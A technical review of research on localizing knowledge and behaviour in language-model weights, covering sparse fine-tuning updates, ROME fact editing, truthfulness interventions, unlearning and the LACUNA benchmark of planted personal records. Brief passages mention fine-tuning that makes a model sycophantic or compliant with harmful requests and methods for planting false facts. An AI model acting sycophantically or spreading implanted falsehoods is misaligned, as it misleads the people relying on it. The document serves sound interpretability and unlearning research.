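Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²]

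where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the average is over prompts and the model's own answers. They prove that the expected gradient for weight i is at most √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training method. For reinforcement learning, the factor is the typical spread of the rewards. For supervised fine-tuning, it measures how far the training answers are from what the model would write, so unfamiliar data allow larger gradients.

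Many weights have low sensitivity because they affect all the likely next words in much the same way. For example, after "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of words for liquids will raise "tea" and "coffee" together, so it hardly changes the choice between them. In Qwen3 1.7B, average sensitivity was 16% of what it would have been if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely.

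This theory does not fully explain which weights change. Adam divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small, steady gradients moves as fast as one with large, steady gradients. A weight moves slowly if its gradients vary widely from step to step relative to their average. If the variation is ten times the average, the net movement is only about a tenth of the learning rate per step, and the weight of 0.02 needs about 260 steps instead of 26. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the expected gradient at one step, and that accumulated changes also depend on noise and the optimizer. They credit *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) with showing that the choice of optimizer strongly affects sparsity.

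### Do different runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but argue that it amplifies a real tendency of training to change some weights more than others. They say that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's answers only slightly, and that the structure of the pretrained network steers the weight updates away from the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly. Rounding hides the smallest changes, leaving visible the weights that training changes more.

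Zhu and colleagues first corrected how unchanged weights were counted. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change, but that could be 10% of a weight of 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues counted every change in the stored value and found that 36 to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The counting method makes a large difference. For DeepScaleR, a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report 53.8% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% using the 0.00001 tolerance.

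The main evidence for a preference is that separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs, which used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along certain rows or columns, and the stripes stayed in place as training continued.

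*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) reports similar evidence from on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. The table gives the share of the weights changed in one run that also changed in another. The first two rows are from Mukherjee and colleagues, and the rest are from Yu and colleagues.

| What differed between the runs | Observed overlap | Expected by chance |
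|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning or distillation | 51.8% | 17.0% |
| Teacher model | 78.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 71.9% | 30.0% |

Some of this overlap would occur even if training did not favor particular weights. Small weights need smaller changes to cross a rounding boundary, and runs from the same starting model have the same small weights. Yu and colleagues found that the smallest tenth of the weights typically accounted for 37% of the visible changes in a distillation run and 30% in a reinforcement learning run from the same model. If a weight's chance of changing depended only on whether it was in this smallest tenth, about 35% of the weights that changed in the distillation run would also change in the reinforcement learning run, compared with 22% if size made no difference. The actual figure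 was 68%. A finer division by size would raise the 35% estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else contributes.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated parts of a model in a way that preserved its function, and the overlap with ordinary runs disappeared. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But a rotation changes which weights are small, so the overlap should also fall if rounding is the cause. Comparing the 32-bit copies of the weights from several runs, before any rounding, would better separate the two explanations.

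Wu and colleagues, also in June 2026, compared pairs of models trained from the same base in separate reinforcement learning runs, and found that the updates in each layer were almost perpendicular to each other. This result is compatible with separate runs favoring the same weights and pushing them in unrelated directions, although it appears to show the opposite, because it measures the direction of the changes and not their positions. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) are perpendicular but change exactly the same two weights. Random movements that differ between runs could also make the updates perpendicular, even if the updates share a smaller useful part.

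The difference in direction matters when the weights of two models are averaged. Averaging two reinforcement learning models produced a model that scored below their average accuracy on school math problems, whereas averaging two supervised models improved performance. Knowing which weights one run changed is therefore a poor guide to how another run changed them.

### Many different sets can learn the same skill

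Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found evidence that training does not depend on one particular set of weights. Using Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they drew 20 random sets of 1% of the weights and trained each set separately with reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these runs matched or exceeded training all the weights on math and on a sorting task, although any two sets shared only about 1% of their weights. Performance fell sharply once the sets contained 0.01% of the weights or less.

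Adewuyi and colleagues propose that training has to move the model along only a few directions, about 44 in one of their experiments, and that each direction is spread over nearly all the weights. Almost any large enough random set of weights can then produce roughly the same movement. They also used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the 1% sets, a hundred times higher than for full training. At that rate, a single step can change a weight of 0.02 even after rounding, so rounding erases far fewer updates.

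In other experiments, the choice of weights did matter, but only by about two percentage points. Yu and colleagues repeated a distillation run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Accuracy on competition math peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for a random set of weights of the same size. On a geometry task with images, another model scored 54.2% with the selected weights, 55.7% with full training and 52.3% with a random set.

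Zhang and colleagues chose the weights before any training, so they didn't need the outcome of one run to set up the next. Panigrahi and colleagues had left open whether useful regions could be found from the pretrained model alone. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information recovered 85% of the improvement from full reinforcement learning on math, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random sets of the same sizes did much worse. This seems to conflict with the success of random sets in the Qwen2.5 experiments. However, Adewuyi and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each set size, which may have made up for a poor choice of weights.

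Training some weights therefore teaches a skill better than training others, but no single set is required. Which weights change depends partly on which ones the optimizer could move easily and which changes were large enough to survive rounding.

### Undoing a known training step

A developer can reverse a training step and restore the previous 16-bit model exactly by recording the positions and old values of the changed weights. Miahi and Belilovsky use similar records, with new values instead of old ones, to send updates between computers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each record takes up about 108 megabytes, while the full model takes 14 gigabytes. Sparsity only makes the record smaller, since a saved copy of the whole model can reverse a dense update just as well.

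Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original may also help when nobody knows what the training was for. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a method that compares the change between a trusted original and its fine-tuned copy with the changes from training runs of known purpose. The method then scores how closely the change resembles those produced by training a model to comply with harmful requests. An auditor could use this score to decide whether to go back to the original.

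Reversing a fine-tuning step removes all of its effects. If one run improved a model's math and also made it sycophantic, restoring the old weights would undo both. A reverse graft could test whether the two effects are separable by restoring only some of the changed weights at a time and measuring math and sycophancy each time. Later training also complicates reversal, because the model may have come to rely on the new values of the weights being restored.

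The list of changed weights also doesn't show where the knowledge behind a behavior is stored. If a run teaches a model that already knows chemistry to answer questions about explosives, restoring the old weights would stop it from answering them but leave its knowledge of chemistry in place. Setting the changed weights to zero would not have the same effect as restoring them, because it also removes what they did before the run, and there can be many of them. PRIME training changed about 23% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 1.6 billion weights, roughly 20,000 times as many as Orgad and colleagues deleted from Llama to suppress harmful answers.

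## Edits to facts and truthfulness that succeed in the wrong place

Orgad and colleagues' pruning method could not isolate factual knowledge, but other researchers have found it easy to overwrite single facts. By changing one weight matrix, they can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. A successful edit is weak evidence that the matrix stored the original fact, because later experiments found that similar edits also work in places where nothing suggests that the model stored the fact.

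### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for locating a fact and then editing it. Its locating step, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
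2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as these enter the model, which usually makes the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but return one vector, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means this one vector carries much of the information needed for the answer.

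Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

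The editing step is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons form a key k, and the product Wk is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Compute the key k\* for the Space Needle by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of its name over a set of texts with different random openings.
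2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for the key k\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, as required. The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including C makes Ŵ the matrix that changes the other stored values least, measured by squared error.

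A case with two neurons shows what C does. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0.5) and some other subject has the key (0, 1). If C were the identity matrix, the other subject would receive 40% of the change meant for the Space Needle. If instead the second neuron were very active in ordinary text, C might have 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The other subject would then receive only about 0.5% of the change, because the edit would rely almost entirely on the first neuron.

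Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the share of cases in which the true answer had the higher probability fell from 78.1% before the edit to 75.4% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that share to 40.4%.

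The edits generalized best around layer 18, close to the layers identified by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers can't show that the original fact was stored in that layer rather than another.

### Tracing results do not predict where an edit will work

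The layers where tracing locates facts and the layers where editing works best can match on average but differ for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They edited each of 652 facts that the model could state correctly, separately at nine layers, and checked whether the edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

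They measured success with a rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made, but ROME still edited them successfully. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

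Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because almost every edit succeeded unless it was in the last layer, which left little other variation for tracing to explain. Other measures leave more for it to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, but adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

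Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a fact is would help more with a different kind of edit. They tried five kinds, each with four editing methods. The last column shows how many percentage points of explained variance the tracing effect added, for the method where it added the most.

| Edit | Aim | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a false answer | 0.2 |
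| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it give the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

Of these editing tasks, fact erasure is the most similar to unlearning, and causal tracing barely helped with it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same setup as causal tracing and has little practical use.

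Each fact might be spread across all the layers, so that an edit to any layer would change part of it. To check this, Hase and colleagues separately analyzed 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing still improved predictions of ROME's edit success by only 0.2 points. Locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, instead of restoring them after adding noise, didn't predict edit success either.

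Their explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing may correctly show where the information travels without showing where to intervene. The experiments cover only short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

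### Random attention heads can make a model truthful

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a case where the evidence for a location seemed much better. Li and colleagues had earlier made Alpaca 7B, a chat model, more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Their method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method adds a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the head's average output on false answers toward its average output on true ones.

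Wang and Veitch repeated this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each setting by multiplying the truthfulness of the answers by their informativeness, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by declining every question. They applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect.

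This is strong evidence by the usual standards because it includes a control for location, but the comparison with random heads doesn't separate the effect of location from the quality of the edit. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors it adds. If the probe on a head is inaccurate, the vector computed for that head will also be noisy, so the edit may fail because the vector is poor rather than because the head is a bad place to edit.

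Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one true (y⁺) and one false (y⁻), using a method called IPO. Let π be the probability an answer has in the edited model and π₀ its probability in the original. IPO minimizes

(log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²

which makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a margin set by τ. At τ = 0.1 the margin is 5, so training aims to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148.

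To confine the edit to certain heads, they used a rank-one LoRA update in each layer, written so that it adds

⟨a, o⟩ Σₕ Wₕbₕ

to the residual stream. The vector o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream, and training chooses a and bₕ. Setting bₕ to zero for every head outside the chosen set means that only the chosen heads' matrices can write the change.

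With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads at once. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, even though the same sets had failed under the simpler method.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. They chose 24 at random and optimized an edit for each. Five of the edits worked as well as training the whole model, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads would work equally well, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

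The single-head edits are less local than their name suggests. Each edit changes the output of only one head, but the term ⟨a, o⟩, which sets the strength of the change for each token, can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. An edit could use one head to detect a false answer and another to correct it. This weakens the claim that one head is enough, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the selected heads, because the random heads had the same advantage.

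The selected heads kept a small lead on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. They may have some special connection to the probabilities the model assigns to answers it is given, even if they have none to the text it generates.

### Adding a signal and deleting one

A successful edit shows that the edited parameters can control an output, but the behavior may have come from other parameters before the edit, because every component that writes to the residual stream can be changed to write something new.

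Suppose three heads add 4, 1 and 0 points to the logit of a true answer, for a total of 5, and a false answer has a logit of 3. Training the third head to subtract 3 points from the true answer makes the model give the false one, even though that head contributed nothing to the original answer. Deleting the third head changes nothing, while deleting the first leaves the true answer with 1 point, so the false one wins. An edit that adds a signal can therefore work in almost any component, whereas deleting a component has an effect only if it already contributed to the answer.

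The criticism applies less to deletion studies. Bair and colleagues set attention heads to zero, which leaves no vector to optimize, and removing five random heads damaged math performance far less than removing the selected ones. Orgad and colleagues' results also did not appear when random weights were used, so both studies still support the claim that a behavior can depend on a small set of parameters.

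Searching for weights to delete can become a kind of training. Specifying which 80,000 of 8 billion weights to delete takes about 1.4 million bits, so the search has ample freedom to create a new behavior instead of removing an old one. The pruned Llama model's new refusals of harmless finance questions, for example, may have come from deleting weights that suppressed refusal.

Randomly chosen weights are too weak a control here, just as the unoptimized edits were for the random heads. A fairer control would set aside a random half of the weights, repeat the whole search in the other half, and delete the best set found there. The closest Orgad and colleagues came to this was deleting the next-ranked weights, which was only modestly less effective in Llama.

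### Editing the components that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to how it selects components. Causal tracing measures only how much a component affects the final answer, so it favors components that extract a fact and turn it into the next word over those that first look the fact up.

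When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in the early layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs convert that information into an answer. If someone edits only the later components, the information is still in the stream, and the model may use it through other components to answer a multiple-choice question. Editing the early MLPs should keep the information out of the stream for every kind of question.

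Guo and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models. Facts in CounterFact don't fall into a few categories that a probe could predict, so the researchers identified the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the MLPs that most influence those components.

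They then fine-tuned only the selected components to give new answers while keeping other facts and ordinary text unchanged. The number of trainable parameters was the same for the lookup set, the sets chosen by their effect on the output, and a random set.

The main experiment edited models to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. Nearly every choice of components to edit worked when the question had the same format as in training. When the question was multiple-choice, edits to the lookup layers beat the other choices by more than 40% in producing the new answer.

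The goal of a second experiment was to make the model forget which sport every basketball player plays. The table gives accuracy after the edit, so lower numbers are better in the first and third columns. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of tracing.

| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | General exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
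| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching appears to work perfectly until the format changes. The model then names the right sport three times out of four, as Guo and colleagues' account predicts. Editing the lookup layers and training the whole model give much closer results. Both score below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the main benefit of the lookup layers over no localization is slightly less damage elsewhere.

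Guo and colleagues' random set failed even on the original question, whereas Wang and Veitch's random heads succeeded. Tuning may partly explain the difference. For their main editing experiments, Guo and colleagues searched for good learning rates for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, but for the random set they reused the rates found for causal tracing. Wang and Veitch's result shows how much better an edit at a given location can work once it is optimized for that location.

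Guo and colleagues also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Scores on the held-out facts reached 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these scores are raw accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so retraining recovered little or nothing after the lookup-layer edits.

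But training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components worked about as well on this test as training the lookup layers. So the result is better evidence that causal tracing is a poor way to choose components than that the lookup layers are uniquely good. The test was uninformative for CounterFact, because no more than 7% came back whichever components were trained.

Results from probes were similar. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly, while edits to the lookup layers removed much more of this information. This evidence isn't entirely independent, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

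They also trained masks that delete selected weights by setting them to zero. Masks confined to the components found by causal tracing or attribution patching reduced accuracy on facts about basketball players to zero, and did so by deleting far fewer weights than masks in the lookup layers. But only the lookup-layer masks still worked when the questions were multiple-choice. A small deletion can therefore suppress an answer while leaving the source of the information intact, and choosing components by the fewest deleted weights would have picked the wrong ones.

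### Whether later work supports choosing a location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no benefit from three other ways of choosing where to unlearn. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Each method ranked the output vectors of the MLP neurons by relevance to the authors the model was meant to forget, and the researchers trained only the top 10%. On a combined score for forgetting and retention, randomly chosen vectors did best in both models. They scored 0.529 in Llama, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the ranked vectors, and 0.582 in OLMo, compared with 0.508 to 0.542.

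Bad rankings could explain this, so the researchers also planted the knowledge in a known 10% of the vectors. Unlearning in those vectors was not significantly better than unlearning in a different random 10%, with any of four unlearning methods (all p-values above 0.3). Five runs per setting may be too few to detect a small advantage, but the average scores were also very close.

These results count against the general idea that unlearning works best where the knowledge is stored. They are weaker evidence against Guo and colleagues, because none of the three ranking methods chose components by their role in looking up facts. Lee and colleagues also didn't retrain the models to test whether the knowledge returned, and the advantage of targeting the lookup layers appeared mainly on rephrased questions and in relearning.

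Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that knowing where a model stores a fact does not reliably show where to remove it. They planted facts through known sets of parameters and computed a score that identified the right set almost perfectly. But the set that stored a fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 targets, about what chance would give. Always using a LoRA adapter would have been the better choice for 35 of the 36.

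Other work is more favorable to localization. *CLUE* (2025) reports that, when removing hazardous knowledge, methods that first locate neurons preserved other abilities much better than plain fine-tuning did. But the two groups of methods also change the weights differently, so localization may not explain the gap. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between vision-language models. The MLP layers it located were important for selectively forgetting a person's identity without examples of what to retain.

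*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) provides the most useful support for choosing components by role. It compared matrices as targets for lasting unlearning and found that the best were the first matrices of the MLPs and the gating matrices, which help determine whether a neuron is active. The proposed reason is that only these matrices can switch a neuron off. Once it is off, gradients no longer reach its incoming or outgoing weights, so retraining can't easily reactivate it.

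That explanation doesn't require the knowledge to be in those matrices. A location can be good for lasting removal because it blocks relearning, just as a location can be good for rewriting a fact because later layers read from it. One could separate the two explanations for Guo and colleagues' results by comparing the lookup MLPs with several random sets of MLPs, tuning the learning rate separately for each set, and testing all of them with new question formats and relearning. If well-tuned random sets did as well, the advantage would come from training MLPs in general, not from finding the ones that look up the fact.

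## Private data planted in known weights

Nobody can grade a localization method on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the right answers. Training adjusts billions of weights at once and leaves no record of which ones hold a particular phone number. Neither ablations nor successful edits can settle which weights hold it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one attribution method's selected weights against another's is circular. If two methods each select 1,000 neurons for the same fact and 900 of them match, both methods might be right, or both might favor neurons that are active on almost any text.

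Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the location first and then training the information into it.

### Planting one sentence at a time

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted 156 sentences in known neurons. The sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested how well five localization methods could find the neurons, measured by recall, the share of the planted neurons that a method found.

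All five methods did much better than chance. The best one, Hard Concrete, learns a mask over all the neurons together instead of scoring each neuron separately. When 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, compared with about 0.5% for random selection.

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized in ordinary training, where they could only switch off the selected neurons and see what the model forgot. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorized texts. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on both. The other texts affected were often related to the target, so removing one mailing address also lowered accuracy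 on other addresses.

The methods ranked in the same order on both tests, which is some reason to trust the test with planted data. But training a few neurons on only one sentence may leave a trace that is unusually easy to find.

### How LACUNA plants personal records

LACUNA plants records during a longer period of training that also includes ordinary text. Boglioni and colleagues built it from two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, in five steps:

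1. Take 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset, with details such as email address, phone number, birth city and driver's license number, and divide them into six groups.
2. Assign each group a random 5% of the individual weights, with no overlap between groups. The input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers are off limits.
3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updates every weight. Text about a person updates only the weights assigned to that person's group, because the training code sets the gradients of all other weights to zero.
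4. Train the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 of the people.
5. From the rest, keep people whose details the model can recite, with three groups forming the forget set and three the retain set.

The forget set and the retain set each occupy a different 15% of the maskable weights. For each type of detail, there are 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. *LACUNA* borrows gradient masking from work such as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which uses it to confine hazardous knowledge during training.

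These sets are far larger than the ones in the pruning experiments. In the 7B model, each group's mask contains roughly 300 million weights for about 200 people. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks of 1% and 2%, but neither model memorized enough of the records to be usable. The records may still need fewer weights than these masks contain, because ordinary training can use whichever weights suit the data best, whereas a random mask limits training to an arbitrary set. A higher learning rate might also have helped with the smaller masks, as it did when Adewuyi and colleagues trained random 1% sets.

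A classifier trained to detect the effect of masking on the weights had an F1 score of 0.485, barely better than the 0.438 expected from guessing. An unlearning method therefore can't easily find the mask by looking for unusual weights.

### Scoring where an edit lands

Boglioni and colleagues know which weights hold the records, so they can check whether an unlearning method changed those weights. They score each weight by how much the method changed it, then calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it, with ties counting as half. A perfectly precise method has an AUC of 1, and a method whose changes are unrelated to the mask has an AUC of 0.5.

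Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first masked weight changed more than all three outside weights, and the second changed more than two of them. The masked weight therefore changed more in five of the six comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores other than the size of the change. One is −(θ_inj − θ_pre)(θ_unl − θ_inj), where θ_pre is the weight before planting, θ_inj its value after planting and θ_unl its value after unlearning. This score is positive when unlearning moves the weight back toward its value before planting. Other scores compare the change with the change the same method makes to a model without planted records. The paper reports whichever score gives the highest AUC, which, if anything, overstates how well the scores perform.

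The AUC also penalizes small edits, even when every change is in the right place. Suppose a method changed 1% of the maskable weights, all of them inside the forget mask. Only one in fifteen of the masked weights would then rank above the untouched weights outside the mask, and the rest would tie with them, so the AUC would be 0.53.

Random masks are also unfair to methods that select whole components. About 15% of the weights in every neuron, head and matrix belong to the forget mask, so no component is a better choice than another. A method that edits a whole matrix will score close to 0.5 even if it would have found the right matrix in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole heads and neurons, and the models memorized the records about as well as with random masks. Running the benchmark on those masks would test these methods more fairly.

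### Clean outputs from imprecise edits

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and constrains each edit to leave a sample of other facts unchanged. MemFlex compares the gradients for the records to forget with those for the records to retain, and trains only the modules where the two point in different directions. SimNPO trains the model to give the private answers a lower probability, with smaller updates for answers that are already unlikely.

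They compared these with OracleGrad, which is given the true forget mask and changes only the weights inside it. The table gives results for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B model second. "Recalled" is the share of tokens in the right answer that the model still predicts correctly.

| Method | Private records recalled | Retained records recalled | Change in exam score (MMLU) | Localization precision (AUC) |
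|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2%, 37.1% | 58.8%, 69.2% | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8%, 1.6% | 98.0%, 100% | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7%, 9.8% | 100%, 100% | −1.8, −28.8 | 0.515, 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6%, 1.6% | 100%, 100% | −1.2, −1.5 | 0.915, 0.911 |

In the model's answers about the invented people, SimNPO left at most 6.8% of the private tokens intact for the other three types of detail. Yet its AUC never rose above 0.516 in either model, so it changed weights inside and outside the mask almost equally. This can happen because many different changes to a network can lower the probability of an answer, and nothing in SimNPO's objective favors changing the weights that learned it.

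The low scores also don't mean that the planted weights are impossible to find. Boglioni and colleagues measured where unlearning methods make their changes, whereas Chang and colleagues tested whether localization methods could identify the planted neurons directly. Nobody has yet reported how well a method like Hard Concrete does on LACUNA's masks.

OracleGrad's AUC is high by construction, since it can't change any weight outside the mask. The AUC may fall short of 1 because training left some masked weights unchanged, perhaps when rounding hid small updates. If about 17% of them were unchanged, they would tie with the untouched weights outside the mask, and the AUC would be 0.915.

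Two of the ordinary methods did damage that the recall figures don't show. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, although the model still reproduced every retained record. In the 1B model, MemFlex left nearly all the retained email answers correct token by token, but the probability of a complete retained answer fell to 1.7%, compared with 99.9% under OracleGrad.

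### What leaked after retraining

Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the last two layers of each unlearned model on other people's records that the model had memorized but that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They asked each model about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted the people whose details leaked at least once. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the retraining supplied none of the forgotten details, so any leak came from the weights or a lucky guess.

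For email addresses, models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the records. Models treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise edits erase information while imprecise ones only obscure it.

The pattern did not hold for every type of detail. Despite its near-chance precision, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's license numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the driver's license numbers of exactly the same people, which suggests that some records are hard to remove with any method.

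Guessing may explain part of the difference between types of detail. An email address often contains its owner's name, so a model that has learned the usual format could guess some addresses in 200 attempts, but would have almost no chance of guessing a license number. Running the same attack on a model that never saw the forgotten records would show how many of the leaks were guesses.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad uses a different objective from the other methods. Its objective, Gradient Difference, minimizes

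L = E_forget[log π(y|x)] − λ E_retain[log π(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x and λ sets the weight given to retention. The first term pushes down the probability of private answers, and the second pushes up the probability of retained ones. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, class it among the methods that aim to remove knowledge instead of merely suppressing it, though they add that such methods often seem to suppress it in practice.

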